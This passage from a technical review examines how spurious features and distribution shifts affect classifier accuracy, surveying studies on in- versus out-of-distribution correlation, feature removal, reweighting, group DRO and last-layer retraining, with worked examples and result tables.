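Miller and colleagues also report exceptions. In Camelyon17, models detect tumours in tissue images, and the OOD images come from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95%. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was also weak when the researchers added random noise to the CIFAR-10 photos (R² of 0.44), and for a version of the wildlife data with a different split between training and test photos.

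To explain the lines, they analyse two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1. The inputs have d dimensions, and each class forms a round, normally distributed cluster with centre yμ and standard deviation σ. The ID accuracy of a linear classifier with weights θ is Φ(m), where m = θᵀμ/(σ‖θ‖) and Φ(m) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below m. The shift replaces μ with αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and σ with γσ. Accuracy then becomes

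Φ((α/γ)m + (β/(γσ)) · θᵀΔ/‖θ‖).

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given θ, so the second term is typically only about β/(γσ√d). Without that term, the two accuracies lie on a straight line once the inverse of Φ is applied to both. Miller and colleagues use the same transformation in their plots. If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy scores about 81.5% after the shift, and one with 95% scores about 87.5%.

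This argument holds only if Δ is independent of the classifier. A reversed shortcut violates that condition because the shift changes a feature the models learned to use. The spread of the data must also keep its shape. Miller and colleagues tested this by giving the noise in the CIFAR-10 photos the same covariance as the photos, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

### When more accurate models do worse

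Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten pretrained networks that differed only in their random seed and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. This pattern disappeared when they plotted all ten networks together and kept only the versions retrained for ten passes, so earlier studies could have missed it.

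These versions differed only slightly in ID accuracy. The decline was much clearer among classifiers that Teney and colleagues trained to rely on different features from one another, which developers would not normally do. But they also found inverse correlations of varying strength in four of five other datasets when they used standard training methods. The study shows that the trade-off occurs in real data but does not show how common it is.

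A shift that only changes how common two groups are can also produce a trade-off. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of several datasets in which 90% of examples came from a majority group and 10% from a minority group. The OOD test had equal numbers from each. If M and m are the accuracies on the majority and minority groups,

ID accuracy = 0.9M + 0.1m,

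OOD accuracy = 0.5M + 0.5m.

If a change to the model raises M by 1 point and lowers m by c points, ID accuracy rises when c is less than 9, and OOD accuracy falls when c is more than 1. Both happen when c is between 1 and 9.

Liang and colleagues plotted models' minority accuracy against their majority accuracy and found a curve. In some parts of the curve, models with higher majority accuracy consistently had lower minority accuracy. A stronger spurious correlation in the training data made the relationship more curved.

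Memorising wrong labels can also reverse the trend. For *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite photos in which the region was a spurious clue to the label, and corrupted training labels with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. With clean labels the correlation was positive, so the spurious clue alone did not reverse the trend. When networks did not fully fit the wrong labels, the correlation was weaker but still positive. Most real datasets probably contain much less label noise than this.

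Their theory concerns nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task but can help a model memorise wrong labels. Suppose that a linear classifier's score is never above 1, and that it gives a weight of 0.01 to each of 500 nuisance features. If a shift moves each feature by an average of 0.5 in the direction that lowers the score, the total change is −2.5, which is enough to reverse a positive answer. With only 100 such features, the change would be −0.5. Sanyal and colleagues prove that, once the combined shift is large enough to outweigh the highest score, the probability of an error on an example with a positive score is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

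Γ = k(τg − C/k)² / (2s²M²).

Here k is the number of nuisance features the classifier uses, and τ and M are the smallest and largest sizes of their weights. The average shift against the classifier is g, its highest score is C, and s measures the random spread of the shift in each feature. With 500 features and s equal to 1, Γ is 22.5, so an error is almost certain.

More data reduced the harm in the earlier regression example, but it can increase the harm here, because a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations with noisy labels, adding data raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

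### Benchmarks and averages that miss the problem

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular benchmarks cannot reveal reliance on spurious correlations because their shifts do not change those correlations in a harmful way. They derive conditions under which a shift can reveal this reliance. Under those conditions, ID and OOD accuracy should not be strongly positively correlated, but they are on most of the leading benchmarks.

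A benchmark that fails this test can still represent the shifts a model will face. If the hospitals that use a model all have the same spurious correlation in their data, the model may do no harm by relying on it. The argument therefore weakens the case that shortcuts are harmless, but doesn't show that harmful shifts are common.

A positive overall trend can also hide a negative one in part of the data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for subsets of OOD examples on which models with higher ID accuracy did worse. They used one set of models to choose the examples and another to test the result. The table shows the largest subsets they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

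| Dataset | OOD examples | Largest subset with an inverse correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 52,823 | 25,000 |
| Camelyon17, one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 |
| Wildlife photos | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| Objects in different artistic styles | 3,929 | 250 |

For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on all the OOD scans and −0.60 on the subset, which contains 77% of them. This can happen if models with higher in-distribution accuracy do slightly worse on the subset and much better on the rest. For example, if accuracy falls from 70% to 67% on the subset and rises from 50% to 80% on the remaining scans, overall accuracy rises from 65% to 70%.

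Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the correlation was near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, so general difficulty does not explain the inverse correlation. The inverse correlation also held when the researchers chose the examples using models from one family and tested models from another. But they selected the subsets for their inverse correlation, so the subsets may not match any group a doctor would recognise. The X-ray subset did have some identifiable features, including a higher share of scans with certain abnormalities of the lung lining (68%, against 61% overall). Wrong test labels could also contribute, because a better model disagrees with a wrong label more often.

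### Do extra features usually help?

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that extra information often helps both in distribution and after a shift. The study compared models that used all available features with models restricted to likely causes of the label. In 16 tasks, the models used tabular data, mostly about people, to predict outcomes such as income, diabetes and death in hospital.

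The diabetes task has 25 features, and the shift is between racial groups. Nastl and Hardt classed four features as causal, including education and former smoking. Their wider "arguably causal" set has 17 features, adding ones such as obesity, which can lead to diabetes but also result from its treatment. The full set also includes likely effects of diabetes, such as high blood pressure.

In all 16 tasks, the models with all the features were more accurate than the causal models, both ID and OOD. Within the margin of error, their accuracy also fell no more than that of the causal models after the shift. Models using the wider set of causal features did better than those using the narrow set, and adding likely effects of the label to the causal features improved OOD accuracy. The results held up when the researchers allowed for individual features being misclassified.

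These comparisons added many features at once. The causal set had 4 of the 23 features for income and 5 of the 7,491 for hospital deaths, so the many useful features added could have masked the effect of a few harmful ones. In the census experiment by Aaronson and colleagues, extra columns also raised accuracy in both states at first, and only the later additions lowered it in Texas.

Nastl and Hardt say that their results do not contradict the theory behind causal prediction. That theory guarantees that a model that uses only the direct causes of the label has the smallest worst-case error under arbitrarily large changes to the features, if the data include all those causes and their effect on the label stays the same. Under mild changes, a model that also uses other features can do much better.

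Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, point out that the second condition often failed in these data. In three of the tasks, many features that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal or arguably causal changed their relation to the label between domains, while many of the other features kept theirs. The classification may have been wrong, or unmeasured factors may have affected both the features and the label.

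They illustrate the role of the shift with

y = ax + s·bᵀr + noise,

where x is a causal feature, r is a set of non-causal features and s is 1 in training. In their simulation, using r improved predictions when s stayed at 1 and made them worse when s became −1. The break-even point is easy to calculate if x and r are independent, all features average zero, and the learner has plenty of data. Let V be the variance that r accounts for in training. After the shift, using r adds (1 − s)²V to the squared error, while leaving it out adds s²V.

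| s after the shift | Added error with r | Added error without r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | V |
| 0.75 | 0.06V | 0.56V |
| 0.5 | 0.25V | 0.25V |
| 0 | V | 0 |
| −1 | 4V | V |

The relation can lose up to half its strength before the extra features do more harm than good. A moderately unstable feature can therefore be worth using, which may explain why ordinary models do well on real tabular data. *When Shift Happens* (2025) also found that ordinary methods performed well on artificial tabular data with varying mixtures of causes and effects, although no method was best in every case.

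### How all the findings can hold

The models on Miller and colleagues' lines mostly learn from the same kind of input, so the lines do not show what happens when developers add a variable. Suppose that a new variable raises every model's ID accuracy by 1 point and lowers its OOD accuracy by 5. The models with the variable would form an equally straight line below the original one. ID and OOD accuracy would still correlate almost perfectly within each set of models, even though adding the variable lowered OOD accuracy.

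Whether in-distribution accuracy predicts accuracy after a shift also depends on how the models differ. When models vary widely in how well they recognise objects, the better ones tend to do better on both tests. Among models of similar ability, differences in how much they use a spurious feature matter more, and these can raise one accuracy while lowering the other. This could explain why Teney and colleagues found that accuracy after the shift declined as in-distribution accuracy rose among versions of a single network.

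A positive correlation across many models or features therefore doesn't show that a particular addition is safe. Adding coordinates lowered OOD accuracy in the cropland task, although adding features helped in all of Nastl and Hardt's tasks.

### Testing an added piece of knowledge

The most direct test is to train one model with the added knowledge and one without it, using the same examples and the same amount of tuning, then compare them in environments excluded from both training and tuning. For a medical model, this means excluding whole hospitals rather than a random selection of scans.

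Developers should repeat the comparison with several random seeds, since Camelyon17 models with the same ID accuracy could differ by 45 points after the shift. They should also test on several held-out environments if possible, because a single new hospital might share the spurious correlation. If the added knowledge raises ID accuracy but lowers accuracy in most new environments, it is probably acting as a shortcut or magnifying estimation errors.

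Developers can test whether the model relies on the added variable by changing that variable and keeping everything else the same. In the earlier two-cue example, randomly reassigning the auxiliary cue among test cases would lower the learned rule's accuracy from 90% to 50%. But reassigning a core feature would also lower the accuracy of a model that uses it, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show that the reliance is harmful. The test can also produce impossible cases, such as a desert photo with the coordinates of a rainforest, and it can miss a shortcut if another input carries the same information, as when the pixels of a scan identify the hospital.

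Developers should also report accuracy for each subgroup, especially the one where a rule based only on the spurious feature gives the wrong answer, because harm from a shortcut should appear there first.

### Why ID validation favours the shortcut

Developers usually choose between models or training settings by testing them on validation data, examples set aside for this purpose. If these examples come from the training distribution, a shortcut works on them too. In the two-cue example, the rule that follows the auxiliary cue scores 90% and the rule that follows the core cue scores 75%, so developers would choose the first, and a larger validation set would only make that choice more certain.

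Teney and colleagues saw the same conflict in Waterbirds and in a dataset of scientific papers from different years. Models often reached their best ID accuracy and their best OOD accuracy at different points in training. They add that studies that choose models by ID accuracy will miss the best OOD models in such cases and may conclude that no trade-off exists.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method for handling new domains is incomplete without a way to choose models. One option is to validate on an environment left out of training, then test on another held-out environment. Choosing a model by its score in the test environment would make that score too optimistic.

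Validating on subgroups can also mislead when the subgroups are tiny. Delzer and Bender describe validation data with only two examples in a minority group. A model that guesses randomly between two labels has a 25% chance of getting both right, so among 20 such models guessing independently, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one gets a perfect score on that group. In their experiments, group-based validation overestimated accuracy on the test data and, for one version of CelebA, led them to choose a worse setting.

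### What the 2026 audits caught

A word can predict a label in the data without affecting a model trained on those data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests whether a classifier uses such patterns by editing the text. A language model proposes suspicious patterns as small programs, and statistical tests select those that predict a label. A language model then removes each selected pattern from example texts while trying to preserve their meaning. If the classifier gives the associated label a lower probability after the edit, it was using the pattern.

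They applied this to natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) supports a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Of ten patterns in the training data, BERT used nine and RoBERTa, a similar but more thoroughly pretrained model, used six. Neither model used the combination of words such as "always" in the premise and "never" in the hypothesis, although this combination raised the odds of a contradiction tenfold.

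On film reviews, the same test found that BERT used none of the 13 word patterns the researchers could check. The model may still have relied on words in the reviews, because an edit that preserves the meaning has to replace one positive word with another, which can support the same answer.

The method only finds patterns that a short program can detect, and an edit that removes a pattern may also change other things. When several patterns occurred together, the edits removed them together, which can exaggerate the effect of each one. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label.

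In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) removed words from the same kind of task to see how much accuracy large language models kept. MNLI is a well-known dataset whose hypotheses often contain clues to the answer, such as "not" in contradictions. ANLI's makers designed it to have fewer. With the nouns removed, models that answered directly kept 36–72% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI and 14–29% on ANLI.

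The models might have memorised MNLI during pretraining. To rule this out, the researchers used new sentence pairs based on Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some pairs were in MNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known clues.

| Share of above-chance accuracy kept | MNLI-style pairs | Pairs without the clues |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns removed (eight models) | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Everything except nouns and verbs removed (seven models) | 42–59% | 62–74% |

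The models did better on the MNLI-style pairs than on the other pairs when the text was complete, but worse when the clue words were missing, which is good evidence that they used those words. With complete text, they also correctly labeled 93–98% of the pairs that lacked these clues. They could therefore do the task without the shortcut, and a high MNLI score cannot show which method they used. The new set is small, most pairs got a label from only one of the 14 volunteers, and the hypotheses in the two styles also differed in length.

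Tests that remove part of the input can mislead in two ways. First, removing words can bias a model towards one answer, which may explain part of the fall in accuracy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI items without nouns. It kept 22% of its above-chance accuracy before correcting for this bias and 49% after. Second, a model may not need the missing text. On yes-or-no questions about biomedical research, models kept 64–89% of their above-chance score without the evidence, most likely because they had already learned the facts.

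*Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence* (Shao, 2026) compares two checks on tests that supply evidence with each question. The first measures how well metadata, such as the type of question, predict the answer without the evidence. The second swaps in evidence from another question and measures how far accuracy falls. In an artificial example built to make the two checks disagree, predicting from metadata alone achieved 64% of the full model's accuracy, which does not look alarming, but swapping the evidence did not lower accuracy at all.

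The second check can fail if the model is too weak. On SNLI, another language inference dataset, swapping the premises barely changed the accuracy of a simple word-counting model but lowered that of four stronger models by 26 to 37 points. The check is also uninformative when nearly every answer is the same. In Shao's version of HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, 578 of the 600 test items had the same label, so a model could score 96% by always choosing that label, whatever evidence it received.

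## Does removing or balancing a known spurious feature help?

Developers who know that a feature is spurious can delete it or change the training so that it no longer predicts the label. Both often help after a distribution shift, but deleting the feature can also make a model less accurate.

### One training example

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, use a single training example to show how removing a spurious feature can make a model less accurate. Two core features, z₁ and z₂, determine both the target, y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, and the spurious feature, s = z₁ + az₂. In the training example, z = [1, 0], so s = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of weights fit this example exactly, and the model uses the set with the smallest norm.

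Without s, the model needs a weight of 2 on z₁, and it gives z₂ a weight of zero because z₂ did not vary in training. With s, it can put a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, which lowers the sum of squared weights from 4 to 2. Its prediction is then z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + az₂, so z₂ has an effective weight of a. The true weight of z₂ is 2, so the squared error per unit of z₂² is (2 − a)² with s and 4 without it.

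| a | Error with s | Error without s |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 9 | 4 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 9 | 4 |

Removing s raises the error if a is between 0 and 4 and lowers it if a is outside that range. Nothing in the training example indicates which case applies.

The general version has any number of core features, with y = θᵀz and s = βᵀz. Let Π be the projection onto the directions that the training examples cover, so that I − Π projects onto the directions they miss, and let Σ be the average of zzᵀ in the test data. The model gives s the weight

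w = βᵀΠθ / (1 + βᵀΠβ).

Now define

A = βᵀ(I − Π)Σ(I − Π)θ and B = βᵀ(I − Π)Σ(I − Π)β.

Using s changes the expected squared error by w²B − 2wA. Removing s therefore raises the error exactly when w and A have the same sign and |w| is less than 2|A|/B. This means keeping s helps when it relates to the target in roughly the same way in the directions that training missed as in those it covered. In the example, w is 1, A is 2aΣ₂₂ and B is a²Σ₂₂, so removing s raises the error when a is between 0 and 4.

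Removing a spurious feature can help some groups of people and harm others. Suppose that a third feature also has a true weight of 2, that s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, and that only z₁ varied in training. The model with s then predicts 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. Its weight on z₂ is correct, but its weight on z₃ is off by 4, compared with 2 for the model without s. Removing s therefore harms a group whose members differ mainly in z₂ and helps one whose members differ mainly in z₃.

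All of this assumes that s remains the same function of z after the shift. If s can change while z stays the same, as when someone edits one word of a comment, the model without s always has the lower worst-case error. Khani and Liang prove this for inputs of limited size.

### Why balanced data give no guarantee

Khani and Liang prove that checking how s relates to the label in the data is not enough to tell whether s is harmless or safe to delete, even if the two are unrelated. When there are at least four core features and fewer training examples than features, they can take almost any list of values for s and y and construct two test sets with those values, such that using s lowers the error on one and raises it on the other.

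In one example, y = z₁ + z₃ and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄. The training points are z = [1, 0, 0, 0], where y is 1, and z = [0, 1, 0, 0], where y is 0. Since s is 1 at both points, it carries no information about y in the training data. The smallest-norm model that fits both points still gives s a weight of 1/3.

| Test examples | s | y | Mean squared error with s | Mean squared error without s |
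|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 2, 1, 0] and [0, 2, 0, 1] | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.94 | 0.5 |
| [0, −2, 1, −4] and [0, 1, 0, 0] | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The values of s and y are the same in both rows and in training, so only the core features can explain the difference. This is a worst-case result about small samples, and it does not show how well balancing works on typical data.

### Removal on photographs and comments

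Khani and Liang then tested removal on real data. On CelebA, a small neural network predicted from a photo whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick. The spurious feature was a separate input that recorded whether the person wore earrings. They used only 1,000 labelled photos.

| Group | Share of photos | Accuracy with the earrings input | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
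| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the earrings input lowered overall accuracy by one point but raised accuracy by 26 points for people who wore earrings without lipstick. If the four groups were equally common, removing it would raise accuracy from 73.3% to 77.6%. On these data, the earrings input raises in-distribution accuracy but would lower accuracy if the groups became equally common.

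For the comments, the task was to detect toxicity, and the spurious features were 17 identity terms such as "gay" and "black". Replacing them with a neutral token lowered overall accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. Accuracy on non-toxic comments had varied by up to 20.5 points depending on which term they contained, and this gap shrank to 1.8 points. But accuracy on toxic comments containing "gay" fell by 40 points. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because certain comments are toxic about one group and harmless about another. Other labels were biased. For example, annotators had marked "username is gay" as toxic.

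How much removing a spurious feature hurts accuracy depends on the amount of training data. In a test with pairs of handwritten digits, the accuracy gap between models with and without the spurious feature shrank as the training set grew, because more examples leave fewer directions in feature space unseen.

### Robust self-training

Robust self-training aims to keep the accuracy that a spurious feature provides without depending on that feature in use. It has three steps:

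1. Train a model on the labelled examples with the spurious feature included.
2. Use this model to label a large set of unlabelled examples, again with the feature included.
3. Train a new model, without the feature, on both sets.

In the single-example case, suppose an unlabelled example has z = [0, 1], so s = a. The model with s labels it a. The new model learns that z₂ should have a weight of a, so it can predict 2z₁ + az₂ without receiving s. Khani and Liang prove that, with enough unlabelled examples, the new model makes the same predictions as the old one in their linear setting, including the same mistakes. If a is 5, the new model is still worse than one that never used s.

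On CelebA, the new model was 83.2% accurate, close to the 83.5% of the model with the earrings input. The model with that input was right whichever value the input took only 66.7% of the time, compared with 83.2% for the new model, which ignores it. Contrary to the linear theory, the new model also kept most of the gain for people with earrings only (58.7%). On the comments, self-training recovered about half of the lost accuracy, reaching 89.6%.

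### Balancing and reweighting

Researchers usually try to make a photograph's background uninformative, because developers cannot delete it from a list of inputs. The standard test is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans, lakes or forests, so that 95% of the training birds of each type appeared on their usual background.

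| Group | Training images |
|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 |

In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on land and water. To estimate in-distribution accuracy, researchers weight the four group accuracies by the groups' shares of the training data.

Subsetting balances the groups by keeping 56 images from each, which discards over 95% of the data. Upsampling keeps every image but draws from each group equally often, so the network trains on each image of a waterbird on land about 62 times as often as each image of a landbird on land. Upweighting multiplies each example's loss by a number inversely proportional to the size of its group, which on average has the same effect as upsampling.

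The earlier two-cue example shows what balancing can do at best. If developers reweight the examples so that the auxiliary cue matches the label half the time, the best rule follows the core cue. That rule is 75% accurate no matter how often the auxiliary cue matches the label, but in-distribution accuracy falls by 15 points.

Reweighting helps less with large networks that memorise the rare examples, as in the earlier comparison of model sizes. If the loss on a waterbird on land is already 0.0001, multiplying it by 62 raises it to only 0.0062, which is still too small to change the network much. Subsetting avoids this problem but discards data, which was also the main drawback of balancing disease rates across hospitals.

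### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Fixed weights may also be the wrong ones, because a small group is not always a difficult one. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts the weights during training. Its goal is to find the model f that minimises

max_g L_g(f),

where L_g(f) is the average loss on group g. Ordinary training can accept a high loss on a rare group in exchange for a slightly lower loss on a common one.

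The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues works as follows:

1. Give every group the same weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. Pick a group at random, draw an example from it and compute the loss.
3. Multiply the group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on this example, in proportion to the group's weight. Then return to step 2.

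Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 2.2, and η is 0.1. If the losses stayed the same, after ten updates for each group the harder group would have e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of the other, or 88% of the total. As the network improves on the harder group, that group's weight stops growing relative to the other's.

Like reweighting, group DRO can fail because a network that fits every training example has almost no loss on any group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried to prevent a perfect fit in two ways, by penalizing large weights 1,000 or more times more strongly than usual and by stopping after a single pass through the data. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test images. For CelebA, the task is now to identify blond hair, and the rarest group is blond men.

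| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

The restrictions alone made ordinary training worse, because a network that cannot fit all the training examples fails on the rare group first. Adding them to group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by up to 47 points.

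Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. To account for this, the researchers added C/√n_g to each group's loss when comparing groups, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. In the strong-penalty setting, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

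### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO trains the whole network to avoid the shortcut. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that this is often unnecessary, because ordinary networks also learn the core feature but give it too little weight. The worst-group accuracy of a network with ordinary training on Waterbirds rose from 73.8% to 93.7% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. Even a network trained without any birds on unusual backgrounds rose from 38.4% to 94%.

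Their method starts with an ordinary network trained on all the data. They discard its last layer, which turns the network's internal features into an answer, and fit a new one on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. The new layer is a logistic regression with a penalty that favors using few features. They repeat the fit ten times on different balanced subsets and average the results. The method takes little compute because the rest of the network stays fixed.

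It cannot recover information that the network never learned. On images like the earlier digit-and-vehicle pairs, when the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the vehicle was hard to decode from the network's features. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, add that a network may discard useful information before its last layer. They improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by selecting features from all layers.

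Researchers had also been surprised to find that retraining the last layer sometimes helped even when the new data seemed as unbalanced as the old. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested this by varying the balance of both datasets while holding the amount of data constant. Retraining gave significant gains only when the new data was better balanced than the old. On Waterbirds and a dataset of online comments, the result closely tracked that of an ordinary network trained entirely on data with the same balance (correlations above 0.9). The benefit therefore comes mostly from balance, which retraining the last layer can provide with little compute.

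Perfectly balanced groups are not always best. On MNLI, where negation words are a misleading cue, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues also note that the balancing method matters when developers balance only the classes. In ordinary training, subsetting can do substantial harm on Waterbirds, as can upsampling and upweighting on CelebA. Retraining the last layer with balanced classes largely repaired the damage.

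### Results from 2019 to 2026

The table gives results from the original 2019 and 2022 papers, which are now mainly of historical interest, and a 2025 comparison from Jo, Kim and Chae's *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*.

| Method | Year | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
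| ERM | 2019 | 97.0% | 63.7% | 94.9% | 47.8% |
| Reweighting | 2019 | 95.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| Group DRO | 2019 | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| ERM | 2022 | 98.1% | 74.9% | 95.3% | 46.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 2022 | 94.2% | 92.9% | 91.3% | 88.3% |
| ERM | 2025 | 97.3% | 62.6% | 94.9% | 47.7% |
| Group DRO | 2025 | 92.7% | 90.6% | 92.6% | 89.3% |
| Last-layer retraining, reusing training data | 2025 | 97.0% | 90.2% | 90.6% | 80.7% |
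| Jo and colleagues' method | 2025 | 92.6% | 90.8% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

Every method raised worst-group accuracy by a large margin but usually lowered average accuracy by two to five points. Ordinary training on a balanced subset, which Kirichenko and colleagues also list, reached 89.1% on the worst group in Waterbirds and 85.6% in CelebA, so even the simplest form of balancing provides most of the gain. On MNLI, however, reweighting did slightly worse than ordinary training (64.8% against 66.4%), while group DRO reached 77.7%.

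The older methods remain competitive. *SAGE* (2026) lists worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 92.9% for last-layer retraining and 89.9% for group DRO. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports the same group DRO scores as Jo and colleagues, including the margins of error. Papers in this area seem to reprint one another's numbers, so their tables do not independently confirm the results. Differences of a point or two also mean little, since ordinary training varied by 12 points on Waterbirds.

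Waterbirds also wrongly labels three landbird species as waterbirds. After Jo and colleagues corrected these labels, group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.1%, a larger change than the differences between the leading methods.

### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

Waterbirds has one spurious feature, but real images often have several. To study this, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built UrbanCars in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. It is a dataset of car pictures with two misleading cues, the background and a nearby object. In training, each cue matches the type of car 95% of the time, independently of the other.

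The table shows how far accuracy falls below the in-distribution score when one or both cues conflict with the car. The "labels used" are the cues the researchers used to define the groups.

| Method | Labels used | Background conflicts | Object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 15.3 points | 11.2 points | 69.2 points |
| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
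| Last-layer retraining | Background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Object | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | Both | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

Group DRO with only the background labels made the drop caused by a misleading object 2.4 times as large as under ordinary training. With only the object labels, it doubled the drop caused by a misleading background. Last-layer retraining enlarged these drops less, to about 1.2 times their size under ordinary training, while training on a balanced subset enlarged them more, to 3.2 and 3.9 times. Still, group DRO with one set of labels did better than ordinary training when both cues were misleading.

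Khani and Liang offer an explanation using a linear model. If the only training example has y = 2, and z₁ and two spurious features all equal 1, the smallest-norm model gives each spurious feature a weight of 2/3. Deleting one raises the other's weight to 1, because the remaining spurious feature makes up part of the deleted feature's contribution to the prediction. They saw a small effect of this kind on CelebA. When hair colour was removed as an input, the share of photos that the model classified correctly regardless of the earrings input fell from 68.5% to 66.7%.

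Labels for both cues solved much of the problem in UrbanCars, but they divide the data into eight groups, and both cues conflict with the car in only 0.25% of the training pictures. Training on a subset that balanced all eight groups cut in-distribution accuracy from 97.6% to 71.1%. Li and colleagues propose a method that requires knowing the kinds of shortcut but not which pictures contain them. They alter one cue at a time, train a separate last layer on each kind of altered picture, and combine the layers according to the kind of change a new picture seems to show. With this method, in-distribution accuracy was 96.7% and the drops were 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points.

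The evidence from natural photos is weaker. Li and colleagues found that ImageNet classifiers use a watermark as a sign of the class "carton". Training on pictures with altered textures made the classifiers less dependent on texture, but adding a watermark then raised their accuracy on cartons by 36 points, compared with 30 before. ImageNet has 50 test pictures of cartons, so the six-point difference is three pictures.

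*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies the related case in which group DRO omits a group. Suppose that three equally common groups have losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 under ordinary training, and that their average, 0.3, is the lowest possible. If group DRO is applied to only the first two groups and brings both losses to 0.3, the third group's loss must rise to at least 0.3. The paper proves a more limited general result, that there is always some group whose omission either makes group DRO no better than ordinary training on the worst loss among the remaining groups, or allows a solution that harms the omitted group.

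Partial knowledge can still be useful. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, Gourabathina and colleagues gave each method information about one identity group, such as Muslims, and measured the worst accuracy across all the identity groups. Ordinary training scored 48.0%, group DRO 62.9% to 66.7%, and last-layer retraining 64.0% to 66.5%. Much of this gain may have come from balancing toxic and non-toxic comments, because retraining the last layer with only the classes balanced scored 61.5% to 63.1%.

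### What each method needs

All of these methods require someone to have named the spurious feature. They differ in what else they require.

| Method | Group labels for training | Examples that conflict with the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the feature | None, but the feature must be separable from the other inputs | None |
| Robust self-training | None, but unlabelled examples must include the feature | None |
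| Balancing, reweighting and group DRO | Every training example | In the training data |
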